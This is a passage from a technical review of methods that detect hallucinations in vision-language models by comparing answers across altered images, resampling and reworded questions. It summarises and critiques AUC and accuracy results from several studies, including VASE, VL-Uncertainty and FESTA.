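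Each model first gave the answer under test, at temperature 0.1. It then gave $n$ answers about the clean image and $n$ about distorted copies, all at temperature 1. The distortions combined rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts and rescaling of up to 10 percent, colour jitter and two types of noise. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared every tested answer with the reference answer and labelled it hallucinated or supported. The procedure was repeated with four prompts, which asked for answers ranging from a bare label to a full sentence.

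The table shows how the AUC of Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD changed with $n$, with embeddings used to group the answers.

| Answer style | Score | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=5$ | $n=10$ | $n=20$ | $n=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Short label | RadFlag | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Short label | VASE | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
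| One sentence | Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| One sentence | RadFlag | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One sentence | VASE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With $n=1$, semantic entropy is useless because a single answer has no spread, but VASE reaches 0.59 to 0.75 across the four prompts and both ways of grouping. At this size VASE amounts to the simple check, because it compares one answer about the clean image with one about the distorted image and scores above zero only if their meanings differ.

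The distortion can't be credited with all of that, because both answers are sampled at temperature 1 and could have differed without it. RadFlag at $n=1$ compares two answers about the clean image and still reaches 0.55 to 0.68. VASE's lead over RadFlag, which is 0.01 to 0.08 depending on the prompt and the grouping, is a better estimate of what the distortions add. It is still a rough estimate, because RadFlag's first answer is generated at a lower temperature.

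With about ten or more samples, VASE loses most of its advantage. For short labels, semantic entropy scores 0.78 and VASE 0.75. The scores for the two middle prompts are within 0.01, and VASE still leads by about 0.02 for full sentences. Gautam treats differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise.

With $n=10$, the result also depends on the model and the dataset. *HEDGE* tests 16 combinations of prompt, grouping and question handling for each model. On VQA-RAD, VASE beat semantic entropy in all 16 for MedGemma but in only four for LLaVA-Med. On KvasirVQA-x1, it did so in all 16 for Qwen2.5-VL, by 0.004 to 0.045 in AUC. The study's best result, an AUC of 0.891 for VASE, came from these runs, where semantic entropy scored 0.876 and RadFlag 0.853 on the same answers.

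The study's table can't separate the effect of adding clean samples from that of adding distorted copies, because raising $n$ adds both. Every distorted copy mixes geometric changes with colour changes and noise, and no test isolates the rotations or shifts. The labels come from one language model, and the study doesn't measure how often a doctor would agree with them. The comparison by number of samples covers only one model on one dataset.

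### Separating the altered picture from the extra samples

A cleaner comparison keeps the number of samples fixed and changes only the picture. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this by sampling ten answers per question, either from the original picture or from ten slightly noisy copies. The questions came from A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about everyday photographs. Adding noise raised the AUC of semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 0.732 to 0.775 on Gemma3-4B and from 0.747 to 0.788 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The labels mark wrong answers of any kind, not only hallucinations.

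In one example from Ta and colleagues, the model called a bag a pouch and repeated "pouch" every time they resampled. On noisy copies of the image, its answers varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". They think that an overconfident encoding of the image suppresses variety in the answers, because sampling rarely picks another answer once one has nearly all the probability. To test this, they took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and sorted them by how definite the model's internal representation of the image was. Semantic entropy was high only where the representation was vague. After they added noise, it rose for the definite cases too.

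Their own score adds a refinement. It weights disagreement by how different the meanings are:

$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ is its most typical answer and $d$ is the distance in meaning. A 7-to-3 split gives $0.42\,d$, so "pouch" against "bag" should count for less than "pouch" against "dog". With this score, they compared four kinds of alteration on A-OKVQA:

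| Model | Unchanged picture | Geometric | Colour | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.745 | 0.742 | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.778 |

The geometric copies combined rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts and rescaling of up to 5 percent, and a slight slant. They helped on Qwen2.5-VL and made no real difference on Gemma3. These mixed results are the most direct evidence on geometric changes in these studies. Noise did better on both models. There was no test of mirror flips or larger rotations.

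It is less clear why noise helps. Ta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.791 when they added noise only to the objects mentioned in a question or its answer, and 0.752 when they added it everywhere else instead. They take the difference as a sign that the score reflects real ambiguity in the relevant parts of the picture. But the AUC for the unchanged picture was 0.711, so more than half of the usual gain came from disturbing parts of the image that should not affect the answer.

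They also warn against rewording the question while changing the image, as VL-Uncertainty does. When they varied both, the answers grouped more by the wording of the question than by the changes to the image, on all four models in that test.

Liao and colleagues similarly tested VASE's components separately, using MedGemma-4B and the 200 open-ended questions of VQA-RAD. Plain semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.7187. Sampling from mildly transformed images instead gave 0.7194, which is no improvement. Comparing clean answers with answers about a noisy image gave 0.7437, and adding the mild transformations to that comparison gave 0.7625. In a separate test of transformation strength, where only the noisy image was transformed, four levels from weak to strong gave similar results. So the crops, rotations and shifts helped only in combination with noise, and even then they were mixed with brightness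 and contrast changes. With 200 questions, a difference of about 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

### Models that repeat themselves

If resampling fails because a model keeps giving the same answer, altering the image should help most with such a model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this in *VIHD*. They tested two medical models, Hulu-4B and Lingshu-7B. With Hulu-4B on the full VQA-RAD test set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.495 and RadFlag 0.500, neither better than guessing, while VASE reached 0.662. RadFlag scored exactly 0.500 on all three of the study's datasets, which suggests that it gave every answer the same score. Perhaps the model hardly varied its answers when asked again, in which case VASE would have worked in the same way as the simple check. But an error in how the researchers ran RadFlag would produce the same number.

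VIHD, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, intervenes inside the model while it writes the answer and leaves the image file unchanged. It finds the half of the language model's layers that draw most on the visual tokens, and in those layers it hides the 10 percent of visual tokens with the highest attention, which is the weight the model gives to each token. It then compares the new answers with the normal ones. The choice of which tokens to hide matters a great deal. Hiding random tokens instead lowered the AUC on VQA-RAD by about 7 points, and hiding those with the least attention had little effect.

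VIHD also has two ways of combining the answers. It averages the two distributions if they are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) and otherwise contrasts them as VASE does. Chen and colleagues reason that losing a few tokens should not change the answer to a general question, such as what kind of scan this is, but may change the answer to a detailed one. In the earlier example with $(0.8, 0.2)$, suppose the altered answers split $(0.7, 0.3)$. VIHD averages the two, and the score rises slightly from 0.65 to 0.66, whereas under VASE it would fall to 0.62. If the altered answers instead split $(0.5, 0.5)$, VIHD contrasts the two, and the score falls to 0.54. A small change therefore counts slightly against the answer, while a large one counts in its favour. On VQA-RAD, VIHD reached 0.782 with Hulu-4B. With Lingshu-7B, its gain over VASE was much smaller, 0.716 against 0.696.

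Asadi and colleagues found a less favourable result for image changes when they tested four medical models in 16 combinations of model and question set. The average AUC was 0.574 for semantic entropy, 0.578 for RadFlag and 0.596 for VASE. VASE's ten extra answers about distorted images improved the average by about 0.02.

The studies label hallucinations differently, which may explain part of this disagreement. Asadi and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both tested MedGemma-4B on the 200 open-ended VQA-RAD questions. Asadi and colleagues found VASE slightly worse than semantic entropy (AUC 0.608 against 0.619), while Liao and colleagues found the VASE-based method clearly better (0.763 against 0.719). The first study took its labels from GREEN, a language model trained to grade radiology reports. The second used the researchers' own procedure, which splits the answer and the reference into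 single facts and compares them. When Liao and colleagues checked 100 answers from each of two datasets by hand, they found that GREEN had labelled 93 of the radiology answers but only 76 of the pathology answers correctly, compared with 99 and 93 for their own procedure. A gain of two to four points is hard to trust when a larger percentage of the labels is wrong.

None of these studies tested a leading commercial model with altered images. That is an important gap, because resampling may miss more errors in newer models. At the same threshold, far fewer of GPT-4.1's wrong answers than of GPT-4o's were unstable under resampling. Altering the image might expose some of the stable wrong answers, but Wienholt and colleagues only repeated the question with the original image.

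### What the checks cost

Comparing a photograph with one mirrored copy takes two calls to the model, one more than answering the question normally. RadFlag and semantic entropy take $n+1$ calls, one for the answer under test and $n$ for the samples, while VASE takes $2n+1$. With ten samples, that is 11 calls against 21. Ta and colleagues sampled only from altered copies and got their gains with no more calls than resampling takes.

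VASE looks weaker when methods are compared at the same number of calls than at the same sample size. With 21 calls, a user could run VASE with $n=10$ or semantic entropy with $n=20$. In Gautam's results for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, semantic entropy is ahead in six of the eight combinations of prompt and grouping, by 0.01 to 0.04, and VASE leads only when the answers are full sentences. With three calls, however, VASE with one pair of samples beats RadFlag with two samples in five of the eight. A changed image is thus most useful to someone who can get only one or two more answers, and loses its value as the number of calls grows.

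Grouping the answers can cost more than generating them. For 15 answers, Wienholt and colleagues needed 210 entailment checks, because each pair has to be tested in both directions. With GPT-4o, they estimated a cost per question of about $0.11 for the answers and $0.61 for the checks. The whole process took about six seconds when run in parallel. Using embeddings instead would cut most of the expense, and yes/no answers need no grouping model. On one A100 graphics processor, Chen and colleagues measured 11.55 seconds per question for VASE and 11.59 for VIHD.

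Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities has a cheaper option. The method of Asadi and colleagues generates one answer and then scores that same text twice, once with the image and once without. It multiplies the variation in the token log-probabilities by a factor that grows with the image's effect on them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(1 + \frac{|G|}{L}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, $G$ is the change in the answer's total log-probability when the image is present, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Its average AUC over the 16 combinations was 0.679, against 0.596 for VASE. The largest gains came on pathology questions, where GREEN's labels are least reliable. Most of the signal also came from $\sigma$, which alone reached 0.670 and requires no second look at the image, altered or otherwise.

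## Which transformations leave the correct answer unchanged

The check's first premise is that changing the image leaves the correct answer alone. If $f(x, q)$ is the correct answer to question $q$ about image $x$, and $Tx$ is the transformed image, the premise requires invariance:

$$f(Tx, q) = f(x, q).$$

Equivariance lets the correct answer change, but only by a known rule $g$:

$$f(Tx, q) = g(f(x, q)),$$

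For a mirror flip and the question "Is the dog on the left or on the right?", $g$ swaps "left" and "right".

Whether a transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged also depends on the question. Flipping a photograph horizontally doesn't change the answer to "Is there a dog?" but reverses the answer to "Is the dog on the left or the right?" The same applies to changes in colour and brightness. For example, converting a picture to greyscale doesn't affect a question about where a car is, but it does affect one about the car's colour.

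Yousaf and colleagues expect a model to give the same output after any of their six transformations, which include rotation, shear, shifts and lower resolution. They can treat the six alike because they always ask their models to list the visible animals, vegetation, objects and trash. But a shift can still push a small bottle out of the frame, which changes the correct answer.

Both formulas describe the correct answer, and a model's answers may not follow them. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image on 46.0 percent of 383 left–right questions, mostly "left" both times. The flip reverses the correct answer, so one answer in each of these pairs was wrong, but a check that expected equal answers would have passed them all.

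### Six questions and what to do with them

If a transformation might change the correct answer, the user can leave out that transformation, rewrite the question so that the answer stays the same, or work out the new correct answer.

| Question | Transformation | Correct answer afterwards | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Mirror flip | The same | Compare the answers directly |
| Is the cup left of the plate? | Mirror flip | "Yes" becomes "no", but "no" may stay | Ask about "right of" |
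| What is written on the sign? | Mirror flip | Unclear, sometimes different | Drop the flip |
| How many people are there? | Crop | The same or lower | Drop the crop |
| Which side of the chest is the fluid on? | Mirror flip | Unclear | Drop the flip |
| Is the squirrel climbing up? | Half turn | Depends on what "up" means | Drop the turn |

Flipping an image left to right usually doesn't change the correct answer to a question about whether something exists or how many there are. But one question in *MIRAGE* (2025), a test set for spatial questions, asks how many brooms are to the right of some hanging plants. After a flip, different brooms are on the right, so the question has to ask about the left to keep the same answer. Another question asks how many cars are reflected in a mirror. The correct number stays the same after a flip, so a lower count is the model's error.

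Mirroring the image reverses the answer to "Is the cup left of the plate?" only if the cup is to one side of the plate. If the cup is directly behind the plate, the answer is "no" both before and after the flip. Changing "left" to "right" in the question avoids this problem, because the cup is left of the plate in the original exactly when it is right of the plate in the mirror image. If "left" and "right" are the only possible answers, swapping them is enough. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) updates its answers this way and reports similar accuracy on original and flipped images, as expected if the new answers are correct.

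Automatically rewriting questions and answers can introduce errors. Wang and Ling (2025), in *SVQA-R1*, used GPT-4o to adapt questions and answers to mirrored pictures for training. Left and right had to swap, while distances and relations such as "in front of" had to stay the same. GPT-4o at first tended to swap words mechanically, and many of the resulting pairs contradicted themselves or the picture. Mechanical swapping can fail when the answer doesn't contain "left" or "right". For example, if the question "Which is on the left, the cup or the plate?" is kept, the answer must change from "the cup" to "the plate". After Wang and Ling added an instruction to verify the result against the flip, most pairs were correct.

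Flips are a poor choice for images of text because they can change the correct answer, even though people can usually decipher mirrored writing. Some letters look the same in a mirror, so a sign that says "TIM" reads "MIT" after a flip, and a model that answers "MIT" has read the flipped image correctly. A small shift is a better choice for text, provided that the sign isn't at the edge of the image.

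A crop can remove people at the margins but cannot add any, so the correct count obeys an inequality:

$$f(\text{crop}, q) \le f(x, q).$$

Only a higher count on the crop is therefore a contradiction. Similarly, if the model answers "Is there a bottle?" with "no" on the original and "yes" on the crop, at least one answer is false. If it answers "yes" and then "no", the crop may have removed the bottle. A hallucinated bottle would produce the same pattern, so a crop gives its clearest evidence about objects the model missed, not ones it invented. Padding is safer because it adds a border and removes nothing.

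The mirrored chest X-ray has no reliable rule $g$, because two different answers are defensible. Radiologists view these images with the patient's right side on the left of the picture, and the heart usually lies towards the patient's left. Someone who reads the mirrored X-ray in the usual way will name the opposite side of the chest. Someone who notices the misplaced heart, or a reversed letter on the side marker, may conclude that the picture was flipped and name the original side. Gautam and Liao and colleagues, who worked with medical images, used small rotations and shifts but no flips.

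The squirrel example raises a similar problem, because "up" can mean towards the top of the picture or away from the ground. The two meanings agree in an ordinary photograph, but after rotating the image 180 degrees, the correct answer is "no" under one meaning and "yes" under the other.

In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) score answers about rotated pictures against the original answers, arguing that people mentally correct a rotated picture's orientation and still see the same relations. This is reasonable for "Is the man riding the horse?" but less convincing for questions about position, since a clockwise quarter turn moves a cup from the left of a plate to above it. In their separate tests of noise, Shin and colleagues left out distortions that alter the geometry of the scene, because these would make the recorded relations invalid. The same objection applies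 to some of their questions about rotated pictures.

They also excluded half turns, partly on the grounds that these preserve the overall arrangement and create no real ambiguity. But a half turn reverses left and right as well as up and down, so the ambiguity can be real, as in the squirrel example. Mentioning the rotation in the question barely improved GPT-5.1's accuracy after quarter turns, even though it would seem to make clear what the question means.

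### The VL-Uncertainty comparison

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, tried twelve kinds of image change in the same hallucination detector, which makes theirs the main direct comparison. The detector works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question about the original image at temperature 0.1. This is the answer under test.
2. Software makes five blurred copies of the image, with blur radii from 0.6 to 1.4.
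3. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, rewords the question five times at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5, so that the later versions tend to stray further from the original.
4. The vision-language model answers the five pairs at a higher temperature. The least blurred image goes with the most cautious rewording, and so on up to the most blurred image.
5. A language model groups the five answers by meaning. If their entropy is above 1, the detector calls the original answer a hallucination.

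Accuracy is the share of questions on which the detector's verdict matches the label. Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 free-form questions, their method beat resampling for all ten, by 0.9 to 11.0 points. They compared the image changes only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where resampling with the unchanged image and question was 72.48 percent accurate, or 158 correct verdicts. The table gives the published percentages and adds the number of correct verdicts for each.

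| Change to the image | Classed as preserving meaning | Accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts out of 218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Yes | 82.11 | 179 |
| Sharpening | Yes | 74.31 | 162 |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 73.85 | 161 |
| Random black pixels | Yes | 73.85 | 161 |
| Brightness | Yes | 72.94 | 159 |
| Random black and white pixels | Yes | 72.02 | 157 |
| Contrast | Yes | 71.56 | 156 |
| Shifting | No | 72.02 | 157 |
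| Flipping | No | 71.56 | 156 |
| Rotation | No | 70.18 | 153 |
| Cropping | No | 67.43 | 147 |
| Erasing a square | No | 64.68 | 141 |

Zhang and colleagues say blur leads because it keeps every object, along with its colour and position, so any variation in the answers should come from the model's own uncertainty. A flip or a crop can change the correct answer, so even a certain model may give varied answers and look uncertain. They compare blurring the image to a short-sighted person taking off their glasses. If the person still recognises the object, they were sure of it.

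The reasoning is sound and fits MM-Vet, which includes questions about text and positions. The numerical evidence for it is much weaker than the 82.11 suggests.

### How well the result holds up

Flipping differs from resampling (asking again) by two questions out of 218, and shifting differs from it by one. With this many questions, an accuracy near 72 percent has a standard error of about 3 points. So the comparison doesn't show that flipping or shifting is worse than resampling, though cropping and erasing probably are.

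Apart from blur, whether a change preserves meaning explains little about the scores. The other six changes in the "yes" group score between 71.56 and 74.31, and two of them do no better than shifting. If blur did well because it preserves meaning, noise and brightness changes should do well too. Combined changes don't follow the pattern either. Rotating the image and shifting it up by 100 pixels scored 73.85, higher than rotation alone (70.18) or shifting alone (72.02).

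Rephrasing complicates the comparison further. In a separate test, blur alone scored 77.06, rephrasing alone 74.31, and both together 82.11. Blur also scores 82.11 in the comparison of image changes, so that row must have included rephrasing, and presumably the others did too. If so, the proper baseline is rephrasing with an unchanged image, at 74.31. Sharpening equals that score, and every other change except blur falls below it. If only the blur row included rephrasing, the fair score for blur is 77.06, which halves its lead over resampling.

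Blur's own result is also fragile. Zhang and colleagues varied the blur radii, the rephrasing model, its temperature, its instructions and the order of the pairs, one at a time. None of the 19 alternatives reached 82.11. Their median is 75.23, which is six questions better than resampling. For example:

- Radii from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 74.31, although three of the five blurred images were the same as before.
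- Two other sets of radii gave 75.69 and 76.15.
- Rewording the question with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger version of the same language model, gave 73.39.
- The same blurred images and the same rewordings, paired in other orders, gave between 72.94 and 75.69.

It seems that the leading method was tried in many settings and the best one was chosen on the same 218 questions used for the comparison, while flips, rotations and crops were each tried in only one setting. Some of the method's lead is therefore probably luck.

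Zhang and colleagues suggest that the order matters because it changes how difficulty is spread across the pairs. Pairing mild blur with mild rewording makes some pairs easy and others hard, so the model gets the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, and this variation reveals its uncertainty. In other orders the pairs may all be about equally hard, and the model gets them all wrong in the same way. But a model that gets the easy pairs right probably also got the original right, since the original is easier still, so the variation would wrongly flag a correct answer.

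The threshold of 1 matters too. Five answers can split in only seven ways:

| Group sizes | Entropy in nats | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.32 |

The entropy of two groups never exceeds 1, whether measured in bits or nats. (With base-10 logarithms, even five different answers would score only 0.70.) The detector therefore passes every answer to a yes/no question, and its accuracy equals the model's share of correct answers. The threshold can work on MM-Vet because free-form answers can fall into three or more groups, but it would be useless for the bottle question.

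This puts flipping at a particular disadvantage. Its five views were two mirrored copies and three upside-down ones, so the model saw only two different pictures, compared with five for blur. If its answers had depended on the picture alone, they would have formed at most two groups, too few for the detector to flag anything. Any third group had to come from the rewordings or from random sampling. The result for flipping also combines the mild mirror flip with the much stranger upside-down picture, so it is weak evidence about the mirror flip alone.

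Accuracy at one threshold is a poor measure of a detector when most answers are wrong. GAVIE, an older method in which a stronger model grades the answers, was right on 23.39 percent of the same questions. Reversing its verdicts would give 76.61 percent, better than everything in the comparison except blur. On the LLaVA-Bench test set, the reversed verdicts would be right 85.00 percent of the time for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 83.33 percent for VL-Uncertainty. GAVIE probably accepted almost every answer. If so, a program that flagged every answer as wrong would do about as well as these detectors.

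AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and Ta and colleagues used it to test VL-Uncertainty on newer models. On MM-Vet, VL-Uncertainty had a lower AUC than semantic entropy with plain resampling, at 0.659 against 0.716 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.693 against 0.722 on Gemma3-4B. Across MM-Vet and two other question sets, it scored higher in only three of eleven comparisons. Ta and colleagues were promoting a rival to VL-Uncertainty, but semantic entropy isn't their method either, so they had no obvious reason to favor it.

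In a comparison that changed the image but not the question, blur beat small geometric changes on only one of the two models. Hiding random patches of the image, at the best of several strengths, scored 0.793 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.783 on Gemma3, slightly higher than adding noise on both. Hiding patches is similar to erasing, which came last in the 2024 comparison. The best transformation seems to depend on the model, the strength of the change and the questions asked.

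### Choosing the transformation by question

A detector can use transformations that change the correct answer, provided that it accounts for the change. *FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) bases its method on this. It defines an equivalent sample as a changed image or question for which an ideal model would give the same answer, and a complementary sample as one for which it would give a different answer to the same kind of task. For a question about "left of", a mirror flip of the image produces a complementary sample. Replacing "in front of" with "behind" in a question also produces one.

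The model should keep its answer on the equivalent samples and change it on the complementary ones. The score adds a penalty for each kind of failure:

$$U = -\ln(\text{share of equivalent samples with the same answer}) - \ln(\text{share of complementary samples with a different answer}).$$

A model that keeps its answer on nine of ten equivalent samples and changes it on nine of ten complementary ones scores $0.105 + 0.105 = 0.21$. A model that answers "left" almost regardless of the picture might keep its answer on all ten equivalent samples but change it on only one complementary sample, for a score of $0 + 2.30 = 2.30$. An ordinary consistency check would pass this second model because it compares answers only on the equivalent samples.

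Bhattacharya and colleagues tested two-choice questions about positions on Gemma-3-12B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Phi-4 and Pixtral-12B. The table shows AUCs averaged over the five models.

| Method | BLINK, 143 questions | VSR, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of resampled answers | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Entropy across altered images | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Equivalent and complementary samples, scored with ordinary entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 |
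| Equivalent and complementary samples, scored with $U$ | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The third row suggests that the gain comes from knowing which answers should change, information that entropy doesn't take into account. The full method used 112 samples per question, but 16 gave nearly the same AUC for most of the models.

This is good evidence for complementary samples but not yet for flips. In the main tests, the complementary samples came from rewritten questions, with equivalent changes to the image. Bhattacharya and colleagues say complementary images are difficult to produce in general, and they tried mirror flips on only 20 left–right questions from BLINK. Flips gave an average AUC of 0.82 over three models, compared with 0.72 for rewritten questions. Switching from rewritten questions to flips raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.57 on LLaVA-1.6. Qwen2.5-VL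 answers 88 percent of the BLINK questions correctly, so the 20 may have contained only two or three errors to detect.

The researchers also chose the transformations themselves, knowing that every question would be about positions. They could turn images grey, for instance, because no question was about colour. A general detector would have to make this choice for each new question. Luo and colleagues adapt to the question by cropping the image around the relevant objects, but this is only one transformation.

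*Self-Aug* (Im, Ali and Gupta, 2025) has the model choose a transformation that destroys the evidence for the answer, rather than one that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The method corrects answers by contrasting the model's word scores for the intact image with those for the damaged one. The model reads the question and picks one of six transformations, which are a crop, a mask that hides part of the image, noise, inverted colours, a mirror flip and a vertical flip. The examples in the prompt pair questions about left and right with the mirror flip, above and below with the vertical flip, counting with the mask, and colour with inversion. On POPE's questions about whether an object is present, the model chose the mask 87.6 percent of the time.

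A hallucination check could also have the model choose the most damaging of the six transformations, and then avoid that one. Choosing takes little compute, since the model doesn't need to process the image again and can reply in fewer than ten tokens if it gives no reasons. But LLaVA-1.5-7B made the same choice as GPT-4o-mini only 64 percent of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter version 66 percent. The other five transformations aren't necessarily safe either, since more than one can change the correct answer. For "How many people are on the left?", a mask, a crop and a mirror flip can all do so.

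The question alone isn't always enough to choose a safe transformation. A mirror flip usually leaves the answer to "What kind of shop is this?" unchanged if there is bread in the window. But if only the lettering above the door reveals what the shop sells, the model has to read mirrored text to answer. Im and colleagues let the model choose the transformation before it sees the image, so a detector that copied their method would miss this difference.

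## Correct answers that change across views

The check's second premise is that a model that draws its answer from the image will repeat that answer on a transformed copy. When correct answers change too, the check raises false alarms. The most direct test of this premise produced the butterfly example, in which a two-pixel shift turned "yes" into "no". Rewording the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" had the same effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues then measured how often such changes happen across thousands of questions.

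### Twenty-seven copies of each image

They made 27 altered copies of every image:

- eight sideways shifts, of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction
- eight copies with a border of 4 to 16 pixels added or cut off on all sides
- one copy shrunk to nine tenths of its size
- two shrunk copies with a black or white border that restores the original size
- two rotations, of 30 degrees each way
- six copies with text such as *Answer "No"* printed near the centre

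The set has no mirror flip. Apart from the printed text, the changes rarely remove or hide anything that a question asks about.

The main test used NaturalBench, whose 7,600 questions each have two possible answers, either yes and no or A and B, so software can compare the answers exactly. An answer counts as stable if it is the same for the original image and every transformed copy, which means the entropy of the answers is zero.

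The table shows how often answers changed. The second column gives the share of all altered copies that got a different answer from the original image. Each later column gives the share of images whose answer changed on at least one copy of the given type. The last two models were tested on only the first 560 images.

| Model | Copies with a changed answer | Images changed by a shift | By a rotation | By printed text | By any of the 27 |
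|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 17% | 17% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 24% | 30% | 28% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 14% | 27% | 13% | 36% |
| InternVL | 6% | 14% | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 19% | 15% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 17% | 16% | 41% | 49% |

A single transformed copy of an image rarely changes the answer, but for the open models, 23 to 52 percent of images have at least one copy that does. The changes are concentrated in certain images. If each of the 27 copies had an independent 7 percent chance of changing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, 86 percent of images would show at least one change, but only 36 percent do. In those images, an average of about five of the 27 copies change the answer.

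LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model in the table, changed its answers least. This isn't evidence that it reads images accurately, because a model that always answered "yes" would never change its answers.

Shrinking an image to nine tenths of its size changed 8 to 9 percent of answers for the two Qwen models but only 2 percent for the other three open models, probably because the models preprocess images differently. LLaVA-1.5 scales every image to the same size, which undoes most of the shrinking. Qwen2.5-VL processes images closer to their original resolution, so shrinking an image changes its grid of patches.

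The 93 percent for GPT-4o comes almost entirely from the printed text, which works as an instruction. Wani and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of adding marks to the image. Text such as "Answer is A" changed 19.2 percent of answers, random letters in the same place changed 6.4 percent, and an empty box changed 4.3 percent. Hallucination checks don't require printing instructions on an image, so the other columns are the relevant ones.

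In those columns, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash do about as badly as the open models. GPT-4o's answer changed on 8 percent of copies for shifts, rotations, borders and shrinking alike. It is odd that a 30-degree tilt and a shift of a few pixels had exactly the same effect. Commercial models can vary their answers even with sampling off, and this would affect every type of copy equally. Some of the 8 percent may therefore have nothing to do with the image. Asking repeatedly about the unchanged image would measure how much the answers vary on their own.

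### Questions that rotation should not affect

Rotation can change the correct answer to questions like the one about the squirrel. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the questions by whether their answers depend on the image's orientation. The answer to a question about the top right brick does, for example, while the answer to "Is the man wearing a gray suit?" does not. They then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps.

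Answers to orientation-dependent questions changed much more often than answers to the other questions, as they should. But many answers to the other questions also changed, even though the correct answers stayed the same. The questions were sorted only by their wording, so a few may be in the wrong group.

Wani and colleagues also tested changes that leave every object in place. On 100 images from GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, blur changed 8.0 percent of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4 percent, similar to the rates for shifts and crops. Adjusting brightness or contrast changed 1.8 percent or less.

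How often the answer changes also depends on the kind of question. On SeedBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, at least one sideways shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31 percent of counting questions, 31 percent of questions about text, and 14 percent of questions about the overall scene. Rotation changed the answer for 26 percent of images in DocVQA, which consists of scanned documents, compared with 14 percent in SeedBench. A user who applies one threshold to all questions will therefore flag answers about counts and text more often than answers about scenes, at least with this model.

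### Error rates of the check

Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report false alarms and missed errors directly. The values given earlier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, an $h$ of about 0.60 and an $f$ of about 0.21, follow from their other figures. Let $A$ be the accuracy on all questions, $s$ the share of stable answers and $a$ the accuracy of those. If the check flags every unstable answer, the shares of wrong and correct answers that it flags are

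$$h = 1 - \frac{s(1-a)}{1-A}, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{sa}{A}.$$

As before, wrong answers stand in for hallucinations and correct ones for grounded answers.

Take 1,000 questions, of which the model answers 787 correctly and 213 wrongly. When the picture changes, 710 answers stay the same. Of these, 625 (88 percent) are correct and 85 are errors that the check misses. The check flags the 290 answers that change, but 162 of them are correct, so about 56 percent of its flags are false alarms. The other 128 are errors.

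The study also reworded each question ten ways and translated it into 11 languages. The same calculation works for those changes:

| What changes | Stable answers | Accuracy of stable answers | Wrong answers flagged ($h$) | Correct answers flagged ($f$) | Flags that fall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 67% | 85% | 53% | 28% | 66% |
| Picture | 71% | 88% | 60% | 21% | 56% |
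| Language | 61% | 87% | 63% | 33% | 66% |
| Picture and wording | 55% | 89% | 72% | 38% | 66% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 82% | 50% | 69% |

Changing the picture catches more errors than changing the wording and flags fewer correct answers. Using every change catches 82 percent of the errors but flags half of all correct answers. Compared with changing the picture alone, it catches 46 more errors per 1,000 questions and flags 234 more correct answers, about five for each extra error. That may be worth it if a doctor reviews every flagged answer and a missed error is dangerous. It is not worthwhile for a program that discards flagged answers, because the accuracy of the remaining answers rises only from 88 percent with picture changes alone to 91 percent with every change.

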